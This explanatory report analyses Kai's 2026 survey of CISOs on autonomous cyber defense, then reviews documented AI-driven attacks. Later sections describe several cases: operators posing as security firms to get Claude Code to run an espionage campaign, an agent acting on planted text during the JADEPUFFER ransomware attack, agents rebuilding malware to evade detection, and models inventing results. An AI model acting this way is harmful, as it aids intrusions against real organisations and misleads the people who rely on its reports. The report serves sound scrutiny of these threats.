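# Kai's 2026 Report on AI-Powered Attacks and Autonomous Cyber Defense

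## Who is Kai, and what does its report argue?

Kai is a cybersecurity company in San Jose, California. In late July 2026, it released the *2026 State of Autonomous Defense Report*, a survey of 500 chief information security officers (CISOs). Kai argues that attackers with artificial intelligence now scout targets, find flaws and strike faster than many security teams can react, and that this speed gap is pushing organizations toward autonomous defense. Autonomous defense systems choose and carry out protective actions without a person approving each one.

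The trade site SecurityInfoWatch reported the findings on July 29, a month after the polling firm Wakefield Research finished questioning the CISOs. On August 10, two sister outlets that cover technology in education ran nearly identical articles, THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* and a Campus Technology piece with almost the same headline. THE Journal's opening sentence attributes the claim about faster attackers to Kai, while Campus Technology's states it without a source and the article first names Kai in the next sentence. This account of the survey relies on that press coverage.

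### How a large company fixes a flaw

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, or in the way someone has configured it, that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using it. When a software maker learns of a vulnerability in its product, it normally publishes a patch, a change to the code that removes the weakness. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the weakness and then exploit it on machines that still run the old version. If attackers exploit a flaw before a fix is available, security people call it a zero-day.

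Fixing a flaw on one laptop takes minutes, but suppose a bank runs 40,000 machines and the maker of a common logging component announces a serious flaw in it. The bank's scanner, a program that compares the software on each machine with a catalogue of known vulnerabilities, reports 900 matches. Each match is called a finding, an alert that one system may have one vulnerability.

An analyst then has to triage the 900 findings, which means deciding which are real and which to deal with first. The scanner may have misread a version number, or the machine may never run the flawed code. It also matters whether an attacker on the internet can reach the machine and how much they would gain by controlling it. The analyst can mistake a harmless finding for a dangerous one (a false positive) or a dangerous finding for a harmless one (a false negative).

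The next step is remediation, which means removing the vulnerability or stopping attackers from using it. The analyst finds out which team owns each machine and asks that team to act. The team tries the patch on a copy first, since a bad patch could stop payments, and waits for a night when the bank can tolerate a restart. If no patch exists, the team may switch off the affected feature or block the traffic that would trigger the flaw. Someone then scans again to confirm that the fix worked. Security professionals call this whole continuing cycle vulnerability and exposure management.

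Vulnerability findings pile up at triage. Anthropic, whose AI models Kai uses, published a promotional case study, *Kai delivers preemptive exposure management with Claude*, in which Kai's chief technology officer, Damiano Bolzoni, says that a skilled analyst can properly investigate 10 to 20 vulnerabilities a day, while Kai's customers had millions of findings waiting. One customer had 2.5 million findings from 5,000 container images (packaged copies of software ready to run). At Bolzoni's rate, investigating them all would take roughly 500 to 1,000 analysts a full year. No company attempts this, and many of the findings are duplicates because the same flawed component appears in thousands of packages. Teams instead sort findings by a rough measure of severity and leave many of the lower-ranked ones open.

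Kai has an obvious reason to stress the backlog, but its competitors describe it too. SiliconANGLE's *Cantina launches with $8M* (2026) covers a rival startup that launched the day after Kai's findings came out. Cantina also focuses on the work that follows detection, arguing that most security teams already find more problems than they can fix.

### Scripts, agents and permission to act

Security teams automated parts of this cycle long before current AI models existed, mostly with scripts. A script is a fixed list of instructions. For example, it might install version 2.4 on every machine on a list at two in the morning, recording any installation errors and moving on. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using software tools and choosing each step based on the result of the last. Given the bank's logging flaw, an agent might read the maker's notice,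 query the inventory for affected machines, find that one runs an old billing program that needs the earlier version, and block the dangerous traffic to that machine instead of patching it.

Nobody at the bank had to write a rule about the billing program. Not needing such rules makes agents attractive, but it also makes them hard to approve. An engineer can read a script before it runs and know what it will do. The engineer can also test an agent on many cases and restrict its tools, but can't list in advance everything it might decide.

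How capable the software is is separate from how much its owner lets it do. A very capable agent may be limited to ranking the findings and drafting a fix for a person to accept or reject, while a crude script may be allowed to change live systems every night with nobody watching. Bad advice wastes some of a reviewer's time, provided the reviewer catches it, but a bad action can take a working system offline before anyone has looked.

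Companies that sell agents differ in how much they leave to people. *Astelia launches agentic AI to cut vulnerability noise* (Tarre, 2026) describes a competing product whose agents assess new vulnerabilities and coordinate the repairs, but which requires human approval at key decision points and logs each action. Kai announced its own product, Auto Remediation, alongside the survey. According to SecurityInfoWatch, it examines each confirmed finding to determine whether software can fix it or a person must step in. If a person is needed, it writes a remediation plan and prepares the change for the technical team. Because the software makes this decision itself, a company that buys it has to trust how it sorts the findings as well as how it repairs them.

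### The company behind the survey

Galina Antova and Bolzoni founded Kai in 2025. Antova, the chief executive, previously ran industrial security services at Siemens and then co-founded Claroty, which protects the computer systems that run factories and other physical facilities. Bolzoni had co-founded SecurityMatters, a company in the same field. Forescout Technologies bought SecurityMatters in 2018, according to Kovacs in *Kai Emerges From Stealth With $125M in Funding for AI Platform*.

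Kai worked out of public view until March 10, 2026, when it announced $125 million in funding. Evolution Equity Partners led the investment, joined by N47 and unnamed strategic investors. In the launch announcement, Kai (2026) reported seven-figure bookings from customers in energy, pharmaceuticals, the car industry and hospitality within ten months of writing its first line of code. Those bookings came quickly for a new company but are still small beside the investment, so the investors were paying mostly for a forecast about where security is going.

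Kai sells a platform of AI agents that take in data from a customer's networks, cloud services and existing security tools, look for weaknesses and signs of intrusion, and respond. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Kai raises $125M to build agent-driven AI security platform* (2026), these responses include cutting an affected machine off from the network and revoking login credentials, without continuous human intervention. Kai wants the platform to replace many separate tools. In Cybercrime Magazine's *Kai* (2026), Antova said that Fortune 500 companies have an average of 80 to 120 security tools each.

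Kai's launch announcement in March already contained most of the argument that the survey would later support, though Wakefield Research did not begin polling until June 15. "Human-driven processes cannot keep pace with machine-speed attacks," Kai wrote. N47, one of its investors, made a similar case in *Operating at the speed of AI*, published on launch day, writing that neither more dashboards nor more staff had solved the problem and presenting Kai as the answer. Kai's founders therefore built a company on this view before commissioning a survey of 500 CISOs about it. That doesn't make the answers false, and an outside pollster collected them, but it is a reason to separate what the CISOs reported from what Kai concludes.

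Kai has since used the survey in its marketing. In August, Antova discussed the results at Black Hat, a large security conference, in SC Media's *The Shift to Machine-Led Security* (2026). The outlet labels the episode as sponsored, and the episode notes direct the audience to a page about Kai. The same month, she told Cybercrime Magazine, in an article that also cited the survey, that "the only chance that we have is machine-to-machine" defense. By November she sounded calmer, but her recommendation was the same. Alspach (2026), in *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*, quotes her as saying that no insurmountable "Armageddon" is coming and that defenders could gain a permanent advantage if organizations invest in faster defense.

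### The argument in four links

Put in order, Kai's case is a chain of four claims:

1. Attackers have become faster, and AI is the reason.
2. Defenders still find, rank and fix flaws at the speed of people.
3. The gap in speed gives attackers the advantage.
4. Organizations are therefore moving to autonomous defense.

Evidence could count for or against each of them separately, and a CISO survey is much better evidence for some than for others.

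It is hard to establish whether AI has made attackers faster. Investigators can measure whether the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation has shrunk, but criminals also share exploit code and buy access from one another, and either habit could shorten that time without AI. Linking the change to AI requires evidence of its use in particular attacks, which most CISOs are in no position to find. In its case study, Anthropic says the time has fallen from weeks to hours, sometimes minutes, but cites no source. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), who have no security product to sell, describe autonomous AI agents as increasingly prevalent in cyberspace. That supports the claim that attackers use AI, but doesn't show whether it has made them faster or by how much. Besides describing a change in pace, Antova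 told Alspach that many AI attacks are "extremely noisy" because the attackers no longer bother to hide. If so, defenders may find some of them easier to notice, though no easier to stop.

CISOs are a good source on how defenders work, since the processes are their own. THE Journal reports that 65% of them say at least half of their vulnerability and exposure management is manual, and that 60% of organizations need more than a week to fix a critical flaw. The manual work may not explain the delay. In the example of the bank, much of the delay came from testing the patch and waiting for a night when the machines could restart. An agent that did the triage in seconds would still have to wait for that night. How much time automation saves depends on which step is slow, and the two percentages don't show that.

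The claim about who has the advantage relies most on opinion. In the survey, 63% of CISOs said that attackers are ahead and 18% said that defenders are. Speed would decide the matter only if attackers got in largely through flaws that faster repair would have closed, and a stolen password works even on a fully patched machine. Alongside its article on Kai, THE Journal ran a notice of research by another vendor, SonicWall, which reported that many breaches at large companies still begin with familiar weaknesses. Those weaknesses may include old unpatched flaws, which would support Kai's case, but AI isn't needed to explain a breach through a flaw left open for a year. Speed also matters after a break-in, when the intruder looks for something worth stealing and the defenders try to notice in time.

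The report's remaining claim is that AI-powered attacks are driving a move to autonomous defense. A single survey can record what companies permit now and what their CISOs expect, but showing a trend takes repeated measurements, and this was the first edition. Even a real trend could have other causes, such as exhausted staff or tight budgets. The survey's term "machine-led" covers any process that software mostly carries out, so a company could count as machine-led if software scans and ranks everything while a person still approves every patch. Defense is autonomous only if the software has permission to act, and 32% of the organizations said they allow automated remediation.

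Kai ends its report with a recommendation more than a finding, writing that what will matter from here on is "how quickly [organizations] can build the trust to let [automation] act". This treats distrust as a delay to overcome, whereas Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, considers it good sense. Durbin was writing eight days before Kai's launch for the Information Security Forum, a membership body for corporate security. He described a market flooded with sales pitches for "autonomous" defenses and was "extremely skeptical" of the promise that a company can install one and stop worrying. Bolzoni is closer to Durbin here than Kai's slogan suggests. He told Anthropic that the CISOs he spoke with would not act autonomously on findings from a system that fell short of their best analysts. A vendor can meet that condition only by showing how often its system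 is wrong.

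## What did the surveyed security chiefs say, and how far can the survey be trusted?

Wakefield Research questioned 500 CISOs for Kai between June 15 and June 29, 2026. All of them worked for private-sector companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, in four markets. SecurityInfoWatch, which reported these details, does not name the markets or explain how Wakefield found the respondents. Neither it nor THE Journal prints the questions, which makes several of the results hard to interpret because their meaning depends on what Wakefield asked.

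In 2024 Wakefield polled 200 American CISOs for the network security company Portnox, with the same revenue floor as Kai's survey. It invited them by email, collected the answers online and set quotas for company size, according to the notes to Portnox's *2025 CISO Perspectives Report Data*. Wakefield may have handled Kai's survey the same way, but that's a guess.

### The published results

The table collects the results that the two outlets published. Each percentage point stands for five CISOs.

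| Subject | What the CISOs reported | Share | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Attackers are ahead | 63% | Both |
| | Defenders are ahead | 18% | THE Journal |
| Preparedness | Prepared for AI-driven attacks | 89% | SecurityInfoWatch |
| | Very prepared | 28% | SecurityInfoWatch |
| Manual and machine-led work | Vulnerability management is at least half manual | 65% | Both |
| | It is mostly or primarily machine-led | 35% | SecurityInfoWatch |
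| | It is primarily machine-led | 6% | THE Journal |
| | It will be mostly or primarily machine-led in 12 to 18 months | 45% | Both |
| Time to fix | Critical flaws take more than a week | 60% | Both |
| | A quarter or more of known flaws stay open past 30 days | 48% | Both |
| Use of automation | Asset discovery and inventory | 55% | Both |
| | Ranking of vulnerabilities | 49% | Both |
| | Remediation | 32% | Both |
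| | Validating fixes and automated actions still takes human intervention | Over 60% | SecurityInfoWatch |
| Barriers to more automation | Lack of trust in automated decisions | 52% | Both |
| | Governance and compliance | 43% | Both |
| | Gaps in skills and talent | 38% | SecurityInfoWatch |
| | Budget | 21% | THE Journal |
| What would raise confidence | Auditability and explainability | 52% | THE Journal |
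| Burnout | Vulnerability management contributes at least moderately | 77% | SecurityInfoWatch |
| | It contributes | 78% | THE Journal |
| | It is a major contributor | 17% | THE Journal |

The two burnout totals could both be right. If 17.4% of CISOs called the work a major cause of burnout and 60.4% a moderate one, the exact total would be 77.8%, which rounds to 78%, while adding the rounded parts gives 77%. The difference is unimportant. A bigger limitation is that the CISOs were describing their teams' exhaustion, and Wakefield did not poll the teams.

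### Machine-led now and machine-led soon

The 65% ("at least half manual") and the 35% ("mostly or primarily machine-led") add up to 100%, so they are probably two halves of one question. Wakefield likely offered a scale from manual through an even split to machine-led, and Kai then grouped the even split with the manual answers. If so, the two figures are one finding and don't separately support Kai's case. The grouping also slightly favors Kai's argument, because a company that does half the work by hand and half by software falls into the 65%, though one could just as truthfully call it at least half automated. Neither outlet gives the size of that middle group.

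In the survey, 35% of companies are mostly or primarily machine-led today, and 45% of CISOs expect theirs to be within 12 to 18 months. The expected rise is ten percentage points, a net change of about 50 companies in the sample. THE Journal's article omits the 35% and gives the 45% forecast along with the 6% of companies that are primarily machine-led today, so readers could mistake the forecast for a sevenfold increase.

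Ten points in about a year would still be a fair amount of change for large companies, which replace their security processes slowly. It would also leave 55% of them doing at least half of the work by hand. The CISOs' deadline falls between June and December 2027, so Kai can check the forecast by repeating the question then. Until someone does, the 45% reflects only plans, and companies often put off plans to change how they run their systems.

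### What the companies let software do

For a report about autonomous defense, the 32% who allow automated remediation is the most important number, and the two outlets describe it differently. SecurityInfoWatch says these companies "permit automated remediation actions", while THE Journal adds "without human approval". A company whose software prepares a patch but installs it only after an engineer clicks a button would count under the first wording but not the second.

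Other results favor the stricter wording but don't settle the matter. Only 55% of CISOs said their company uses automation for asset discovery, which means finding out which machines and programs the company has. Scanners have long done that job, and nearly every company of this size probably runs one. The 55% makes more sense if Wakefield asked what software may do without a person's approval. Just over 60% said people still have to step in, which also fits this reading, since that group and the 32% together would account for almost everybody. But some respondents may have ticked only the tasks for which they use AI, which would also produce a low figure for asset discovery.

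Even with the stricter wording, a yes shows little about how much freedom the software has. A company that lets its laptops update their web browsers overnight allows remediation without human approval, and so does one that lets an AI agent rewrite the firewall rules around its payment system. Both CISOs would answer yes, though the second company is much closer to what Kai means by autonomous defense. THE Journal presents the 32% as a major change in how security teams think about AI, but the published result doesn't mention AI, and an unattended script would also count. The share of large companies that let an AI agent choose and carry out its own fixes could be far below 32%.

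### Attackers ahead, companies prepared

In the survey, 63% of CISOs said attackers have the advantage, 18% said defenders do, and the remaining 19% gave some other answer. SecurityInfoWatch reports that the 63% believe attackers have the advantage "because of AI", but THE Journal's report doesn't include that phrase. If those words were in Wakefield's question, respondents were given the cause rather than naming it themselves. Plenty of security people think attackers have always had the upper hand, since an intruder needs only one way in and the defender has to guard all of them. A CISO who holds that view and has seen no effect from AI would probably still have picked attackers. The 63% is therefore decent evidence that CISOs are pessimistic, but not that AI is the reason.

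Although 63% of respondents said attackers are ahead, 89% said their own organization is prepared. Those figures add up to 152%, so at least 52% of respondents must have said both. The two views don't contradict each other, because a company can be well prepared even if attackers have the advantage. But a CISO who tells a pollster that the company is unprepared is criticizing their own work, which is a reason to discount the 89%.

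Only 28% of the CISOs called their organization very prepared, so the other 61% counted in the 89% chose a weaker answer, perhaps "somewhat prepared". Cybercrime Magazine's August profile of Kai contrasted the 89% with all the manual work but left out the 28%, which makes the contrast weaker.

An earlier survey that asked a different question got the opposite result. In 2025, the email security company Proofpoint reported that 58% of the CISOs it surveyed considered their organization unprepared to respond to a cyberattack, according to Security Today's *Survey* (2025). At most 42%, then, felt prepared, less than half of Kai's figure a year later. Readiness surely didn't double in that time. The two companies polled different people, and Proofpoint asked about serious attacks in general, while Kai asked about AI-driven ones. Those should be harder to prepare for if Kai is right about them.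 Such a large difference suggests that neither figure is a reliable guide to how well the surveyed organizations would cope.

### Repair times from memory

The repair times, given in days, are executives' answers to a questionnaire, and the executives may have read them from a dashboard or estimated them. Two honest CISOs can also count the same repair differently. Suppose a company's scanner finds a flaw ten days after the software maker announces it, and the team patches it four days later. The repair took four days if counted from the scan, which is within Kai's one-week threshold, but two weeks if counted from the announcement. Companies may also define "critical" differently. One may accept the severity score in a public catalogue, while another lowers the score for any machine that attackers can't reach from the internet.

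In the survey, 48% of CISOs said their companies leave a quarter or more of their known vulnerabilities open past 30 days. Unless many answered that they didn't know, about half believe their companies close more than three quarters of known flaws within a month. That is hard to reconcile with the account of Kai's chief technology officer, who described customers with millions of findings waiting. The CISOs may have counted only the flaws their teams had decided to fix and left out the many low-ranked ones. If so, the backlog is worse than the survey suggests, which would help Kai's argument. Scanner records and repair tickets are much better evidence of the backlog than anyone's recollection.

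### What holds automation back

THE Journal reports that 52% of CISOs named lack of trust as the biggest barrier to more automation. That can't be right, because the four published shares, which include 43% for governance and 38% for skills, add up to 154%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one barrier. More CISOs chose lack of trust than any other barrier the outlets list, which is a weaker result than a majority ranking it first.

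Based on the low figure for budget, THE Journal suggested that lack of confidence in AI systems is holding organizations back more than lack of money. That is plausible for the companies in this sample, which all have annual revenue of at least $500 million. But the two barriers are hard to separate, because a company that wants to build trust in an automated system by testing it for months on copies of its own machines has to pay engineers to do that.

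When asked what would make them more confident in machine-led remediation, 52% of the security chiefs chose auditability and explainability, meaning that people can check what the system did and understand why. Hardly anyone would feel less confident with such a record, so the question is why 48% didn't choose it. They may have had to pick a few items from a longer list, and they may also have wanted proof that the system is right, which a good explanation doesn't provide.

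### The margin of error

If Wakefield had drawn its 500 CISOs at random from all the CISOs at companies of this kind, statisticians could say how far chance alone might have moved the results. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of people who took part. For the 63% who said that attackers are ahead, this comes to 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 500), or 0.042. The true share would then probably lie within about four points of 63%, between 59% and 67%. Smaller shares have smaller margins, about two points for the 6% who are primarily machine-led. Smaller groups have larger ones. If Wakefield took 125 CISOs from each of the four markets, a result for one market would be uncertain by eight or nine points.

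The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance in random sampling, not for the possibility that some kinds of CISO are more likely to take part than others. If CISOs who think attackers are ahead were twice as likely to answer an invitation to a survey about AI attacks, a true share of 46% would show up as 63%. Polling 5,000 people instead of 500 would shrink the margin of error to just over one point, but the result would still be 17 points too high.

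Even in that hypothetical case, more CISOs would favor the attackers (46%) than the defenders (about 26%). Only a stronger bias would reverse that order, so the survey is fairly reliable on which side leads, but not on the exact size of the lead.

Whether anything like this happened depends on how Wakefield recruited respondents. *The Most Underused Tool in PR*, a guide from the public relations agency Sterling PR, passes on advice from the American Association for Public Opinion Research. The association treats random samples as the standard and asks for special care with samples of people who have signed up to take surveys. Pollsters often have to rely on such volunteers to reach busy executives. Quotas like those in the Portnox survey can give the sample the right proportion of very large companies, but they can't ensure that the CISOs who reply resemble those who don't.

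Wakefield published a margin of error of 6.9 points for the Portnox survey, though its notes don't explain how it chose whom to invite. The standard formula gives that margin for 200 people when opinion is evenly split. If Kai's numbers appear with a similar margin, their actual uncertainty is at least that large.

### Did the speed gap push anyone?

None of the published results tests the claim, made in coverage of Kai's report, that the speed gap is "pushing" organizations toward AI-powered defense. Wakefield asked what stands in the way of more automation, but neither outlet mentions a question about why companies had automated. The burnout figures fit equally well with the explanation that companies automate triage because it wears out their staff. There is no earlier edition for comparison, so the 35% figure can't show a shift toward AI-powered defense.

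Kai may already have the data for a more useful test. If automation speeds up repair, the 175 companies in the sample that are mostly or primarily machine-led should be less likely than the other 325 to take more than a week to fix a critical flaw. The published totals don't show whether they are. About 300 of the 500 companies take more than a week. If those include all 175 machine-led companies, only 125 of the other 325 are slow, which would suggest that automation doesn't help or even slows repair. If they include none, 300 of the other 325 are slow, which would suggest that automation helps a great deal. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and anyone with the individual answers could work it out in a few minutes. With groups of this size, a difference of more than about nine percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance.

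Such a comparison wouldn't prove that automation was the cause, since a well-funded security team may both buy more software and patch faster. But unlike the opinion questions, it would bear directly on Kai's recommendation. The Public Relations Society of America's *4 Ways to Ensure Research Holds Up to Media Scrutiny* similarly warns members not to use findings about perceptions for claims that go beyond "what was actually measured".

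### A survey with a sponsor

Within two weeks of their release, three trade outlets covered the results of the survey Kai paid for. Wakefield Research's business is helping clients get such coverage. Its website calls it the leading firm for published research used in "earned media" (news coverage that a company doesn't pay for) and tells public relations agencies that it knows "how to turn surveys into stories". O'Dwyer's short profile of one of the firm's senior partners, *Nathan Richter*, also lists lead generation, or finding potential customers, among the uses of the research.

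Using an outside pollster corrects some problems. Kai's sales staff did not collect the answers, and Wakefield would risk its reputation by inventing any, since its clients need journalists to believe the numbers. Richter has published an article warning communications staff about synthetic data, the pollsters' term for AI-generated answers used in place of real respondents' answers. Wakefield also designs questionnaires professionally and would probably write a better one than a vendor would.

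The sponsor still chooses the subject and usually decides which answers to put in the headline. Wakefield writes the questionnaires and analysis in-house, but for a client with something to sell, and on its website it promises clients "a compelling story – not endless 'maybes'". A fair account of 500 CISOs' views on AI would include a lot of uncertainty. Some of it may be among the 19% who gave neither attackers nor defenders the advantage, a group that neither outlet mentions.

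Absolute Security's *The State of Enterprise Cyber Resilience Research Series* describes the software company's own survey of 1,000 American and British CISOs as an examination of "why enterprise defense and recovery can no longer be manual". Respondents to a survey with that purpose can supply reasons, but they have little opportunity to disagree with the premise. Kai's report is also open to the suspicion that its conclusion came before its data, because Kai first made the argument four months before the report came out.

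In Kai's favor, it published some results that don't help it sell autonomous defense. Only 6% of the CISOs called their approach primarily machine-led, and about half distrust automated decisions. Few researchers without a commercial interest could afford to question 500 executives at companies this large, so surveys of CISOs often wouldn't happen without a sponsor. Kai's survey is most useful where CISOs report on their own operations, such as which tasks they have automated.

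### Large companies and schools

Many of the people who read about the survey work in education, and the survey didn't cover them. Wakefield polled only private-sector companies, which excludes public school districts and state universities. THE Journal described the respondents as "500 CISOs worldwide" and did not mention that the survey was limited to private companies in four markets with a minimum revenue.

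The difference could run in either direction. A district with 3,000 laptops and one operating system may patch faster than a bank with 40,000 machines and an old billing program that its staff are afraid to change. But the district may also have no CISO and only two technicians, who leave flaws unpatched because they are busy with other work. Budget ranked well below trust in Kai's list of barriers, but a district that can't fill a security job might well rank it first. A school official deciding whether to buy autonomous defense would learn more from counting the district's unpatched machines, and how many days each has waited, than from any percentage in the table.

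## Are attackers using AI to break in faster?

Kai's report claims that attackers using AI are faster at scouting targets, finding flaws and attacking. Few CISOs can check this, but investigators sometimes can. An AI company can read what attackers asked its models to do, and careless attackers leave their own servers open to anyone who finds the address.

Most of these investigators have something to sell. Anthropic sells AI models, including to Kai, and security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Their accounts are still much better evidence than a survey, because they cover specific break-ins and several include details that make the AI look bad.

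### Scouting many targets at once

Before an attack, attackers do reconnaissance to find out which of an organization's machines face the internet, what software they run and which look weak. Attackers have long used scanning programs for this, but a scanner only returns a list. Somebody has to read it and decide which machines to examine further.

AI did much of that reading in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scout them. The operators pretended to work for legitimate security firms so that Claude would treat the work as defensive testing. Claude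 examined several targets in parallel. Inside one victim's network, it mapped the connected systems and identified the valuable ones, such as databases, without a person directing each step.

At its peak, the group's system made several requests per second. No person can read answers that fast, so the rate is good evidence that nobody was checking each step. It doesn't show how much time the system saved on scouting compared with ordinary scanners and a few experienced analysts, and Anthropic doesn't make that comparison.

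Smaller groups have since built similar systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August 2026, describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. Their AI agents scanned chosen industries, checked the results for known flaws and used them to widen the next round of scanning. The group targeted roughly fifty organizations, and parts of its operation kept running while the operators were away.

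In October 2026, the security company Trend Micro found an even more orderly operation while investigating whether AI had played a part in leaks that a string of Japanese companies had announced from their web systems. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), whose title means "Not only ARTEX", after an AI hacking tool, examines three servers that attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes the most automated of the three. The server's operator divided the work among 44 AI agents, which tested at least 19 organizations in a short period and produced a report on each in the same format.

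A long list of targets doesn't by itself show that attackers used AI. CyberInsider reports that Talos, Cisco's security research group, found roughly 170,000 web addresses on a server belonging to a Chinese-speaking criminal group that Talos calls UAT-10147. The group does use AI, but a simple script could have compiled that list.

There is good evidence that AI lets a small group study dozens of organizations at once, but none of these investigators measured how much faster AI makes scouting a single one.

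### Finding new flaws

An attacker can look for a known flaw that the victim hasn't fixed or try to discover a new one, which has usually taken a specialist. Anthropic says two shortages used to limit attackers, one of working exploits and the other of people skilled enough to use them.

The Changsha group was working on both shortages. It set up agents that took apart the software of network equipment and security products, guessed where it might be weak, wrote an exploit and tested it on copies in the group's lab, repeating these steps until something worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may have been false alarms, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product that companies install to detect intruders. People built the workflows, used their results and took part in the break-ins.

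A lone attacker can do something similar on a smaller scale. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to build and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked against at least four websites in a campaign aimed at European political parties, media and think tanks.

The strongest models can do more than either of these attackers did. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Palo Alto Networks used another AI system to confirm 14,090 flaws in two months, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). Both companies were trying to find flaws before attackers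 did. As of August 2026, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with Mythos, and the attackers it caught were using weaker models.

Many attackers don't need new flaws. In the Talos newsletter *Is cyber missing the marque*, Baccio advises companies worried about UAT-10147 to start by patching known flaws in internet-facing programs. One attacker that Trend Micro studied ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 using published flaws, ordinary management functions and passwords left in configuration files. For the bank with 40,000 machines, the more immediate problem is that AI lets attackers try every old flaw on every machine with little effort.

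### From entry to theft

Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign gives times for two stages of an attack. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, preparing an exploit and using it, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. People also had to authorize the use of stolen passwords to move deeper into a network.

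Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign, though that figure depends a lot on what one counts as work. In the two examples, people account for at most 14% of the time (ten minutes to the AI's one hour, or twenty minutes to its two hours) and possibly less than 2%. But they used that time to decide whether an attack went ahead, so their share of the important decisions would be much larger.

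The AI often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so its operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called these false findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets.

Some thefts in 2026 were quick. Anthropic describes criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. In one break-in, they started with one stolen developer's token, a kind of digital key, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The criminals gave the AI general goals and left the details to it, and they often didn't understand the systems they had broken into.

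Three hours is fast, but Anthropic doesn't say how long a similar theft takes without AI, and an attacker whose key grants enough access can be quick without it. Most of these intrusions also began with stolen credentials, so they support Kai's case for faster detection more than its case for faster repair.

The clearest gain in speed may be in avoiding detection. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognized its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until no product flagged it. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognize an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to make new ones. Anthropic now thinks capable attackers can, "at least in theory", rebuild faster than defenders can respond.

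### The JADEPUFFER attack

On July 1, 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig published what it considers the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack from start to finish. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand money to restore it. Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER.

In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes how the agent entered a server through a flaw that already had a fix, searched the server for passwords and keys, and moved on to a separate production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note, then deleted whole databases.

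Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so Clark relies on the traces it left as evidence. The attack code was full of comments explaining each choice, including which databases were most valuable. People rarely write such comments in a command they will use once, but AI models routinely do. The agent also acted on plain-language text planted on the target, which an ordinary scanner wouldn't have interpreted.

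The best measurement of machine speed in any of these cases comes from a failed login. The agent had created an administrator account for itself but couldn't log in with it. Thirty-one seconds after the attempt failed, the agent sent 15 lines of new code that fixed the cause, and 11 seconds later it logged in. Clark argues convincingly that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the fix. But the measurement covers only the repair of one small mistake.

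Clark's evidence that the agent did everything on its own is weaker. The agent logged in to the production database with a password for the most powerful account, but Sysdig never saw it steal that password. If a person supplied the password, that person did one of the hardest parts of the attack.

The extortion was poorly executed. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the attacker couldn't have restored the data for a victim who paid. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, and Clark can't tell whether the model copied it from there or the operator controls it.

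Other security companies played the case down. Expel's *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026) cites its researcher Aaron Walton's view that a distinctly unskilled person was still directing the AI. ZeroFox points out that the attack had only one victim and used a flaw patched long ago, and it considers the code that such agents write unreliable. Both companies are right that the attack was of poor quality, but an operator with little skill still caused the victim to lose its data.

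### What the strongest models do in tests

The cases above depend on which models the attackers had access to and how well they used them. Tests show what attackers could do with more capable models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to take them over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small test network, which had weak defenses. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened that network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to get through. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took over the network.

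The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. For comparison, a criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data.

Real attackers would face obstacles that the test left out. The institute turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Nobody was defending the network, so the test can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed or how they would have performed against a security team that kept locking them out.

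Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works for the US government, runs a wider comparison called the Cyber Weapon Index. A model's score is the average of two marks out of 100:

Cyber Weapon Index = (vulnerability research score + kill chain attainment score) / 2

The vulnerability research score measures whether the model can find flaws in finished software without seeing the source code. The kill chain attainment score measures how far the model gets through a break-in, from first scouting to full control of a network, with and without a stolen password to start from. Booz Allen takes the results from the network's logs, so a model gets no credit for falsely claiming success.

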